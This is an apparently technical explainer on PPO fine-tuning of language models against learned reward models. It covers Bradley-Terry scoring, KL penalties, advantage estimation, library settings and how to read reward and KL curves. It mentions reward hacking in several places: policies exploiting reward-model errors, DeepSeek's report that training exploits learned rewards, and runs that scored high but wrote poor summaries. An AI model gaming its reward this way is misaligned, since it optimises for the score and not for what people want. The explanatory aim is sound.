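# Reward-model scores in PPO fine-tuning of language models, and what the reward curve shows

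## Training a language model against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model toward responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. The reward model gives each response to a prompt a number, called the *score*, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. People who run this training usually watch a plot of the average score per batch of responses, and they want to see it rise.

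The reward is learned from comparisons between answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Comparing two answers is also much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

### One Reddit post through three stages

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI experiment in which a model learns to write very short summaries of Reddit posts. They used open language models from the Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In one sample post, a 22-year-old who has been with a girlfriend for five years has developed feelings for a friend, has confessed this to the girlfriend under pressure, and wants the feelings to go away.

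The base model has only learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. It gives advice instead of summarizing the post, then repeats nearly identical sentences about relationships until it reaches the length limit.

**Supervised fine-tuning** mostly fixes this. The model trains on 116,722 posts with human-written summaries, still predicting the next token, and learns to write one short summary and stop. Its summary of the post is now a single sentence about having feelings for a friend and not knowing how to get over them. This is accurate but lacks detail and leaves out the girlfriend.

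**Reward model training** uses a different dataset, in which labelers saw a post with two candidate summaries and marked the better one. Huang and colleagues trained on 92,858 of these comparisons. They took a copy of the fine-tuned model, gave it a new output layer that produces one number, and trained it to give the preferred summary the higher number. They then shifted all scores by a constant so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

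In **reinforcement learning**, the fine-tuned model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Training ran for a million summaries. By the end, the 1-billion-parameter model's summary of the post mentions the five years with the girlfriend and the other person, includes the words "the feelings are driving me crazy", and ends with a question about what to do.

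The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored every version:

| Summary of the post | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model | −6.72 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −3.42 |
| Human-written reference | −1.66 |
| After PPO | 2.87 |

The PPO summary scores about 4.5 points higher than the human one, but it omits the confession, which the human summary mentions. A reader could reasonably rank the human summary higher.

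### From comparisons to scores

Labelers never supply a score. They only supply choices, so the reward model needs some assumption that links the two, and nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose each response has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that a judge picks response A over response B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, so that $r$ can be any number, and divide through by $e^{r_A}$. What comes out is

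$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88 percent.

Training then amounts to maximum likelihood. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

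$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset. As an illustration, imagine that a labeler preferred the human summary of the Reddit post to the supervised model's. The scores in the table differ by 1.76, which gives that choice a probability of 85 percent and a loss of 0.16. Had the labeler chosen the other way, the loss would be 1.92, and the gradient would push the two scores together much harder.

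The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt changes no predicted choice, so the data cannot determine a zero point. Huang and colleagues' shift to a mean of zero was a harmless convention.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one number per response captures what people want, up to random error. Liu and colleagues stress that real feedback is noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next, so a single score has to represent a mix of preferences. In practice, the model fits labelers' choices only loosely. Huang and colleagues' largest reward model picked the summary labelers preferred in 69 percent of held-out comparisons, many of them between summaries from models that the training data didn't cover. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 4.5-point lead for the PPO summary over the human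 one implies a 99 percent chance that a labeler would prefer it, but this figure reflects the reward model's scores and is best not read as a forecast of labelers' choices.

### The objective, and what PPO does with it

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, which defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The whole response counts as one action, and the episode ends after it. The next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on what the model just wrote.

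The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model. A second copy, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays frozen, and training measures the policy's drift from it by the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler):

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

To estimate the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, one samples responses from the policy, divides each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At zero nats the two distributions are identical, and with each additional nat, the ratio for a typical response from the policy grows by a factor of about 2.7.

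The quantity to maximize is the mean score minus a charge for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The *penalized reward* is the score minus the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so 20 nats of drift lower the penalized reward by one point. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of responses, and a policy that drifts far enough may find text that exploits the reward model's errors instead of text that people like. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes much of the research as a matter of how best to use a "KL budget".

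PPO is one procedure for maximizing this objective. At each step, the policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, predicts from each partial response how much reward is still to come. PPO raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than predicted (a positive *advantage*) and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. It reuses each batch for several updates, with four passes in Huang and colleagues' setup. After the first pass, the policy differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses, so the batch becomes a less reliable guide. PPO therefore compares each token's new probability with its old one and, at the common setting, gives no further credit for moving it more than 20 percent in the favored direction. This helps keep a few lucky scores from changing the policy too much in one step. The limit applies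 to how far the policy moves from where it was one batch ago, whereas the KL penalty applies to how far it has moved since the start of training.

### From Atari to ChatGPT

The approach began outside language modeling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare short stretches of an agent's play in Atari games, trained a reward predictor on their choices, and trained the agent to maximize the predicted reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Lambert credits that paper with formalizing much of the vocabulary still in use, including learned reward models and KL distances. The Reddit experiment that Huang and colleagues rebuilt comes from *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020).

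Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then applied the method to general instructions in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), and called the result InstructGPT. Lambert gives roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, which look like small numbers now. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in data collection, and Anthropic and Meta have since used RLHF for Claude and Llama.

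### Present use, and the near relatives

PPO against a learned reward is still the standard example. Liu and colleagues (2026) list PPO among the most widely adopted algorithms in RLHF. It is hard to tell from outside how many of today's leading commercial models are trained this way because, as Lambert notes, their developers have not released full details of their training. In published recipes, learning from preferences has become one stage among several. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparison pairs and so produces no curve of sampled scores. According to Lambert, most current innovation is in a different kind of reinforcement learning, where a program checks the answer.

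**Program-checked rewards** replace the reward model with a test. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the report on the reasoning model of that name, describes the usual form: a math answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, and code has to pass a set of test cases. The mean reward is then close to a success rate, which is easier to interpret than a learned score. Tests can also be incomplete, though, and they only exist where someone can write one. DeepSeek's team didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because, in their experience, large-scale training finds ways to exploit them. They did use them for general requests such as creative writing, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, made the comparisons behind their helpfulness reward model.

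The choice of algorithm is separate from the choice of reward. Two algorithms related to PPO omit the value model and instead compare each response with others to the same prompt.

**RLOO** (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses per prompt and subtracts the mean score of the other responses from each response's score. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best one gets an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4, and that single number applies to the whole response.

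**GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the mean reward of the entire group from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the same response gets (6 − 3)/1.87, or about 1.6. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on each update but puts the KL term directly into the loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token. DeepSeek-R1's training used batches of 16 responses to each of 32 questions and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The KL value in such a run measures drift since the last replacement, so it can't be compared with one from a run whose reference model stays frozen.

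The reasons for dropping the value model are largely practical. The value model is usually about as big as the policy, and predicting the final reward from half a response is hard, especially when a long chain of reasoning may reverse itself later. The difference in quality may be small. In *DeepSeek-R1*'s own comparison, which used one model and one math task, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly as well after tuning. Reward curves from RLOO or GRPO runs are therefore indirect evidence about PPO, and they are more relevant to questions about the reward model than to questions about the update.

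### A line that goes up

A run in Huang and colleagues' study uses a million summaries in batches of 512, which makes about 1,950 steps. In their experiments, the mean score per batch is jagged but rises over training. After training, GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs also reached high penalized reward, but the same judge preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. A rising reward curve alone therefore doesn't show whether a model's summaries are good.

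## How one PPO step scores responses and updates the model

A PPO run repeats the same loop many times, about 1,950 in Huang and colleagues' summarization experiment. Each iteration uses a batch of prompts to update the policy slightly and adds one point to the reward curve. The loop involves the policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model, but training changes only the policy and the value model.

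### Drawing prompts and sampling responses

Huang and colleagues reuse the Reddit posts from supervised fine-tuning. They shuffle the posts, draw a batch for each step, and reshuffle when none are left, so each post comes up eight or nine times in a run. The code puts each post into a fixed template (subreddit, title, text, then "TL;DR:"). The template has no space after the final colon, because a trailing space changes how the tokenizer splits the text and can lead to odd generations. If a formatted post runs past 512 tokens, the code drops its last paragraph instead of cutting it off mid-sentence.

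The policy then samples one response per prompt, token by token, at a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely tokens somewhat more than the model's own probabilities do. Generating these responses is the slow part of PPO training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took more than 95 percent of PPO's training time with a 13-billion-parameter chat model.

A response ends when the policy produces the EOS (end-of-sequence) token. In the summarization experiment, the policy always samples 53 tokens, the length of the longest human-written summary in the dataset, even if an EOS token comes earlier. The code then replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding, so the reward model doesn't receive the text that followed it. When verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library, estimates advantages, it uses a mask that is zero at every position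 after the EOS token.

### Reading the score at the EOS token

The reward model reads the prompt and response together, and its output layer can produce a number, called a *logit*, at every token. Huang and colleagues print these logits for one response, which begins "Been with GF for" and ends "leave me alone?". Their policy and reward model each have a billion parameters.

| Token | Be | en | with | GF | … | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
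|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −4.87 | −4.47 | −5.85 | −4.99 | … | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The score is 0.65, and the code discards the outputs to its left. Those outputs don't show that the response starts badly and recovers in its last few words. The reward model's training loss compares only the outputs at the EOS tokens of two complete responses, so no human judgment constrained the output at "GF". The earlier outputs come from the same weights, so they aren't random, but their level has no agreed meaning. Huang and colleagues found that outputs before the EOS token were negative almost everywhere, for all their policies and reward models.

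The EOS position is also the only one where the network's input includes both the whole response and the marker that it has ended. Any other token that reliably marks the end would work equally well. Huang and colleagues cite a remark by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI's newer systems take the score at a special reward token.

### Responses that never end

Sometimes the policy generates all 53 tokens without producing an EOS token. The reward model still outputs a number at the last token, but it wasn't trained to make that number meaningful. Huang and colleagues therefore replace it with a fixed −1, which they call the "EOS trick". This gives every response a defined score and encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

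The constant score of −1 goes back to Ziegler and colleagues, who in 2019 checked responses for natural stopping points instead of EOS tokens. A summary needed a line break between tokens 55 and 75, and a story continuation needed a period between tokens 16 and 24. Responses that lacked these scored −1. The team's reward model gave the starting model's responses scores with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so −1 was one standard deviation below that mean.

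A score of −1 for an unfinished response can be too high on another reward model's scale. Huang and colleagues' largest reward model gave −3.42 to the supervised model's finished summary of the Reddit post, so an unfinished response given −1 would have scored higher. Ivison and colleagues make this less likely by allowing up to 1,024 tokens and giving truncated responses a large negative reward, such as −10.

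TRL, a widely used training library, subtracts a penalty from the score of an unfinished response instead of replacing the score, according to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation. The user chooses the size of the penalty, and the documentation's example commands use 1.0. The final score therefore still depends on the reward model's output at a position it wasn't trained to score. If a response like the one in the table were cut off mid-sentence, that output would probably be low anyway, but a different reward model might not score it low. Hugging Face recommends the penalty but leaves it off by default, and the default settings don't specify a stop token either.

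### Building a reward for every token

PPO treats each token as a separate action, so it needs a reward for each one. The code runs the response through the policy and the reference model and records the log-probability that each gives to every token. Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy as it stood when it wrote the batch. The KL term for token $t$ is

$$k_t = \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

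where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. For a response of $T$ tokens with score $s$, the per-token reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta k_t & \text{for } t < T, \\ -\beta k_t + s & \text{for } t = T. \end{cases}$$

Each token's reward includes a KL penalty for that token's drift from the reference model, and the last token's reward also includes the score. The KL terms sum over the response to the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probabilities under the two models, so the per-token rewards sum to the penalized reward. The *get_rewards_ppo* function in PyTorch's torchtune library computes these rewards from one score per response, two lists of log-probabilities and a KL coefficient.

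A single $k_t$ is negative when the policy samples a token to which it now assigns a lower probability than the reference model does. The token then receives a small bonus. KL divergence, which is an average over the policy's responses, is never negative, although the value for one token or one response can be.

Most implementations keep $\beta$ fixed. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues instead adjusted it after each batch, because runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KL divergences. They set a target KL, such as 10 nats for the task of writing positive continuations, and raised $\beta$ by up to 2 percent when the measured KL was above the target or lowered it by up to 2 percent when it was below.

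### Estimating advantages

Almost all of the reward arrives at the last token, though the earlier tokens helped to earn it. To spread the credit, PPO considers everything that follows each token. The *return* at token $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 in all the configurations discussed here, so the final score counts in full even for the first token.

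Almost any response to an easy prompt scores well, so a high return alone doesn't show that a token was a good choice. PPO therefore needs a baseline $V_t$, which is the return that the value model predicts just before token $t$. Huang et al. and Ivison et al. both start the value model as a copy of the reward model, while some other implementations start from a plain language model. A fresh copy of the reward model produces outputs like the row in the table above, which are negative nearly everywhere before the end. It then has to learn to predict the final outcome mid-response.

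The simplest estimate of the advantage is $G_t - V_t$. This is noisy, because a return depends on every random choice later in the response. PPO normally uses *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which starts from the one-step surprise

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad V_{T+1} = 0,$$

the change in the outlook when token $t$ appears. The advantage is a weighted sum of this surprise and all later ones:

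$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^{l}\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much PPO relies on the value model's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and the formula reduces to $G_t - V_t$. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula keeps only the prediction error at the current step, so any mistake in the value model directly affects the advantage.

The usual setting, λ = 0.95, greatly reduces the weight of later prediction errors when responses are long. In a 53-token summary, an error at the last token reaches the first token with a weight of $0.95^{52}$, or about 7 percent. Over a thousand tokens, the weight is practically zero. The final score then affects the updates to the first tokens almost entirely through the value model's predictions, so a poor value model can seriously harm training.

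### A four-token example

Suppose the policy answers a prompt with "Lost my job" and an EOS token, and the reward model scores this response 1.00. The settings are $\beta = 0.05$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The KL terms and value estimates are invented.

| | Lost | my | job | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL term $k_t$ | 2.00 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| KL penalty $-\beta k_t$ | −0.10 | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
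| Reward $r_t$ | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Return $G_t$ | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Value estimate $V_t$ | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Surprise $\delta_t$ | 0.00 | −0.22 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| Advantage $A_t$ | −0.54 | −0.57 | −0.37 | −0.21 |

The policy is about seven times as likely as the reference model to open with "Lost" ($e^{2} \approx 7.4$), and the KL penalty for this is 0.10. Each token's return is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. The first return, 0.90, therefore equals the penalized reward, which is the score of 1.00 minus 0.05 times the total KL of 2.00.

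PPO also computes the advantages backward from the last token. No token follows EOS, so its advantage is just its temporal-difference error, which is its reward minus its predicted value, $0.99 - 1.20 = -0.21$. For "job", the error also includes the next token's predicted value, giving $0.03 + 1.20 - 1.40 = -0.17$, and adding 0.95 times the EOS advantage gives −0.37. The same rule gives −0.57 for "my" and −0.54 for "Lost".

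The score is positive, but every advantage is negative, so PPO lowers the probability of all four tokens. The advantages are negative because the value model predicted a return of 1.50 on this prompt and the actual return was only 0.90. If the value model had predicted one point less at every position, the advantages would have been 0.31, 0.33, 0.58 and 0.79, and PPO would have made the same response, with the same score, more likely. Once the value model has learned the zero point of the scores, that zero point doesn't affect whether a response becomes more or less likely.

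The baseline also changes, because the value model trains on the same batch. Its loss is half the squared gap between $V_t$ and $G_t$ (0.18 for the first token here). After enough responses to similar prompts have lower returns than it predicted, its predictions fall. When the policy improves, the value model's predictions rise, and a response that had a positive advantage early in training can have a negative one later.

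### Whitening

Most implementations rescale the advantages before the update. This step, *advantage whitening*, subtracts the batch mean from each advantage and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose the value model generally predicts too high, so that the batch's advantages have a mean of −0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.50. The four advantages in the example then become 0.32, 0.26, 0.66 and 0.98. The response fell short of the prediction, but by less than the batch average, so the update now raises its probability. All six PPO implementations in Ivison and colleagues' overview, which include their own and a closely related pair, whiten advantages.

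*Reward whitening* comes earlier and is more contentious. It divides the per-token rewards by their standard deviation but keeps their mean $\mu$, which it does by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and adding the mean back:

$$r_t' = \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \frac{r_t}{\sigma} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it acts as a small bonus or penalty for length. When the mean is positive and the standard deviation is below 1, the term is negative and penalizes each extra token. This may be part of why Huang and colleagues got shorter summaries with reward whitening. The judge also preferred those summaries less often, but the difference largely disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length. Ivison and colleagues do not use reward whitening.

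### The clipped update

With the advantages in hand, PPO changes the policy's weights. For each token, it tracks the ratio between the token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote the batch,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, and it maximizes the average over all tokens of

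$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, usually 0.8 and 1.2. (Ivison and colleagues print the ratio with the reference model in the denominator. Hugging Face defines it against the old policy, as here, and that is the version that limits the size of a single step.)

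Suppose the old probability of "job" was 0.30. Its advantage is −0.37, so the objective improves as the probability falls, until it reaches 0.24, a ratio of 0.8. Below that, the clipped term applies, so the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. Clipping doesn't remove the gradient in the other direction. If updates for other tokens raise the probability of "job" to 0.40, the minimum is the unclipped term, and the gradient still pushes the probability back down. The ratio can also fall below 0.8 despite clipping, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens in the batch can lower it further.

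Before the first update on a batch, the policy hasn't changed yet, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping starts to matter only when the code reuses the batch. Huang and colleagues make four passes over each batch, with one update on the whole batch per pass, for around 7,800 updates in a run. Ivison and colleagues make one pass over 64 responses in a single update, so clipping should have no effect with these settings.

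They chose this setup after finding that several passes over a batch made training unstable. They also tried generating 512 responses at a time and updating on 64 at a time, so that later updates relied on older log-probabilities and value estimates. This severely destabilized training, and they traced the problem to the value model, whose loss fell too slowly for the advantages to be reliable. Recomputing the log-probabilities and values before each update fixed it. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average benchmark result dropped only from 61.7 to 61.1 percent. Four passes worked for short summaries, so the right number of passes probably depends on the task and the quality of the value model.

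### Settings side by side

The table compares the two studies with TRL's defaults as of July 2026, when the library kept its PPO trainer in an experimental module.

| Setting | Huang and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues | TRL default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per batch | 512 | 64 | 8 per device |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.05 | 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models | 0.05 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 4 |
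| Clip range $\varepsilon$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ | 1 and 0.95 | 1 and 0.95 | 1 and 0.95 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Longest response, in tokens | 53 | 1,024 | 53 |
| No EOS token | Score becomes −1 | Score becomes a large negative number, such as −10 | No penalty |
| Reward whitening | Tried with and without | Off | Off |

TRL bases its trainer on Huang and colleagues' work, which explains most of the agreement between their settings, including a response limit of 53 tokens that suits Reddit summaries but few other tasks. However, TRL's default batch size on a single device is 8 responses, so anyone who wants the original 512 has to set it. Hugging Face's benchmark run uses 64 per device, or 512 on eight devices.

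### Scoring errors that raise no error message

A reward model returns a number for any sequence of tokens, so most scoring mistakes don't crash the program, and the reward curve often still looks reasonable.

Using the wrong chat template is an easy mistake when the policy and the reward model come from different model families. A chat template surrounds each turn of a conversation with special tokens that identify the speaker, and families use different ones. If the code passes the policy's text to the reward model unchanged, the reward model receives special tokens that never occurred in its training, and the score may be read from the wrong token. The reward curve will usually start at an odd level, but it can still rise because PPO trains the policy to increase whatever score the reward model returns, even one only loosely connected to labelers' preferences.

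A simple test is to score the same few responses with both the training code and the reward model's own evaluation code. The scores should agree almost exactly. When Huang and colleagues switched the padding from right to left, their largest reward model's average score changed by about 0.0005, so a gap of half a point would suggest a formatting problem.

Many programs use **the same token for padding and EOS**. During supervised fine-tuning, the code ignores padding when it computes the loss, so it also ignores the EOS token, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues warn against the practice for this reason. In PPO, such a model repeatedly runs to the length limit. With the EOS trick, nearly every response then scores −1, and the curve stays flat at that level because equal scores give PPO no basis for favoring one response over another. If a few responses do end and score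 higher, the curve may instead climb steeply as the policy learns to stop, even though the rest of what it writes changes little.

The other problem arises when the code looks for the score. Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and reads the score one position before it. If padding and EOS share a token, the search stops at EOS, and the code reads the score of the token before it. For the response in the earlier table, it would read 0.24 at the question mark instead of 0.65. The reward curve shifts but can still rise, even though the policy is learning from a reward-model output that was never trained on comparisons.

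Leaving dropout on makes the log-probabilities unreliable. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same text gets a slightly different probability each time. This adds noise to the KL terms and makes the ratios differ from 1 before the first update, so PPO clips some tokens because of random variation. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off throughout for this reason. If dropout is on in the policy, the reward curve will probably rise more slowly or become unstable. If it is on in the reward model, the scores become noisy and the curve more jagged. The ratio is a better check than the reward curve because it should be 1 on the first pass, apart from rounding. Hugging Face logs the average ratio, which should stay near 1, and treats values such as 2 or 0.1 as a sign that updates are too large.

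In the best-known accident of this kind, Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories in a positive tone when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The combined effect kept the text close to natural language while training pushed the policy toward the lowest-rated content. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

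Such a bug is obvious from the plot if the program logs the reward model's output before the flip, because the mean score falls steeply from the start. If the program logs the score after the flip, the curve rises as it would in a run without the bug.

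## What the plotted numbers measure

A PPO run logs several curves, and at least two of them could go by the name "reward". TRL records these four batch averages, which Hugging Face defines in the trainer's documentation:

| TRL's name | What it averages over the batch |
|---|---|
| *objective/scores* | The score of each response |
| *objective/kl* | The sum of each response's per-token KL terms |
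| *objective/non_score_reward* | That sum times $\beta$ |
| *objective/rlhf_reward* | The score minus the KL penalty |

"The reward curve" usually means the batch mean score. Another plotted number is the mean penalized reward, which Hugging Face calls the ultimate objective of RLHF training and says should keep rising if training works as intended.

The sign of *objective/non_score_reward* differs between TRL's documentation and its 2024 code. The documentation gives it as $\beta$ times the KL, a positive penalty to be subtracted from the score. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a note on an early version of the library, uses the same convention. In a 2023 blog post about OpenAI's original code, Huang and colleagues add the same positive product to the score. Taken literally, this would reward the policy for drifting away from the reference model, so it is almost certainly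 an error in the text. Working code has to add $-\beta k_t$ to each token's reward, and a program that logs the sum of those terms, as TRL's trainer did in its 2024 releases, will plot a negative number.

The log can be used to check the sign of the KL penalty in any version. When *objective/kl* is positive, *objective/rlhf_reward* should be lower than *objective/scores* by $\beta$ times the KL. If it is higher, the KL term has the wrong sign in either the logging or the training.

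### A rising score with a flat penalized reward

Here is an invented run with $\beta = 0.05$:

| Step | Mean score | KL (nats) | KL penalty | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 600 | 1.6 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,200 | 2.1 | 26 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The mean score more than doubles, but the penalty for the policy's drift cancels the whole gain, so the quantity that PPO maximizes has not improved since step 200. A plot of the mean score alone would not show this.

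This doesn't prove that the summaries failed to improve, because the penalized reward depends on the KL coefficient $\beta$, which the experimenter chooses. With $\beta = 0.02$ and the same scores and KL values, the penalized reward would rise from 0.92 to 1.58.

A rising penalized reward doesn't prove that responses are improving either. Huang and colleagues report KL values of about 50 and 85 nats for the two 1-billion-parameter runs whose summaries the judge disliked. With their $\beta$ of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points. Both runs still had higher penalized rewards than the others, so their reward-model scores must have risen by more than the penalty.

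If the program adjusts $\beta$ during training, the penalized reward can also change when the policy doesn't. In Huang and colleagues' blog post, $\beta$ starts at 0.15 and the target KL is 6 nats. At that starting $\beta$, a policy with a mean score of 2.0 and a KL of 6 nats has a penalized reward of 1.1. If the controller had doubled $\beta$ by then, the same policy would have a penalized reward of 0.2. An adaptive $\beta$ is therefore worth plotting next to the reward curve.

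### Why the KL curve is noisy and can go negative

The exact KL divergence is an average over every response the policy could write. There are too many to enumerate, so *objective/kl* is an estimate from the responses in one batch. The log-ratio for a single response can be negative, and the average over a small batch can be negative too.

A toy case shows how large the noise can be. Suppose there are only two possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Sampling the first response produces an estimate of $\log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182$, and sampling the second produces $\log(0.4/0.5) = -0.223$. The true KL divergence is the average with the policy's own weights:

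$$0.6 \times 0.182 - 0.4 \times 0.223 = 0.020.$$

The estimate has two possible values, neither close to 0.020. Its standard deviation is about 0.2, ten times the quantity it estimates. The average over a batch of 8 responses is negative about 41 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for a batch of 512.

TRL also offers a second estimator, which it calls k3 (the default is k1). With $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for the sampled token, it is

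$$k3 = (\rho - 1) - \log \rho.$$

The $-\log \rho$ term is the old estimate. The added $\rho - 1$ averages to zero over the policy's samples, so it cancels much of the noise without changing the expected value. In the toy case, k3 gives 0.016 for the first response and 0.027 for the second. Both are positive, and their average over the policy's samples is 0.020, the correct value.

Sampling noise doesn't explain a KL curve that stays well below zero in large batches, because the noise would average out. The guarantee that KL divergence is nonnegative holds only if the responses are sampled from the same distribution the code uses to compute their probabilities. Sampling temperature can easily cause a mismatch. If the policy samples at a temperature of 0.7, the code must also divide the logits (the raw outputs behind the probabilities) by 0.7 before it computes log-probabilities. When Huang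 and colleagues left out this division in an informal test, the KL rose faster than they expected and performance got worse.

With that correction, the plotted KL describes the policy at its sampling temperature, so KL curves from runs at different temperatures aren't directly comparable. The plotted KL also depends on response length, because the estimate is a sum over tokens. A drift of 0.2 nats per token comes to about 11 nats for a 53-token summary and 200 nats for a 1,000-token answer.

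TRL also logs *policy/approxkl_avg*, which is easy to confuse with *objective/kl*. It measures the change between consecutive policies, whereas *objective/kl* measures the distance from the reference model. Their scales are very different. In Huang and colleagues' blog experiments, two versions of the Adam optimizer produced approximate KL values of about 0.0004 and 0.002 early in training. In one run with a larger model and the more aggressive version of Adam, *objective/kl* reached 17.5 nats.

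### The arbitrary zero

The score axis has a problem that a bigger batch doesn't help with. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the zero point open, and the zero can even differ from one prompt to the next. Any function of the prompt, $c(x)$, that one adds to the scores cancels from the loss:

$$[r(x,y_c) + c(x)] - [r(x,y_r) + c(x)] = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

The function $c$ can take any value for each prompt, for example +10 for posts about relationships and −3 for posts about parents. The value of this *prompt offset* depends on incidental factors such as the reward model's starting weights and the path that training took.

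The offset doesn't change which policy maximizes the objective, because it adds the same $c(x)$ to every policy's expected score on prompt $x$. It cancels exactly in RLOO and GRPO, but PPO's value model has to learn it.

This affects what readers can learn from the plot. Huang and colleagues report scores from the same 6.9-billion-parameter reward model for a second Reddit post. In that post, the writer's mother wakes them with a loud TV, and the writer retaliates by playing "Gangnam Style" until she shuts off the internet.

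| Summary | Girlfriend post | Loud TV post |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −6.72 | −7.42 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −3.42 | −3.99 |
| Human-written reference | −1.66 | 1.34 |
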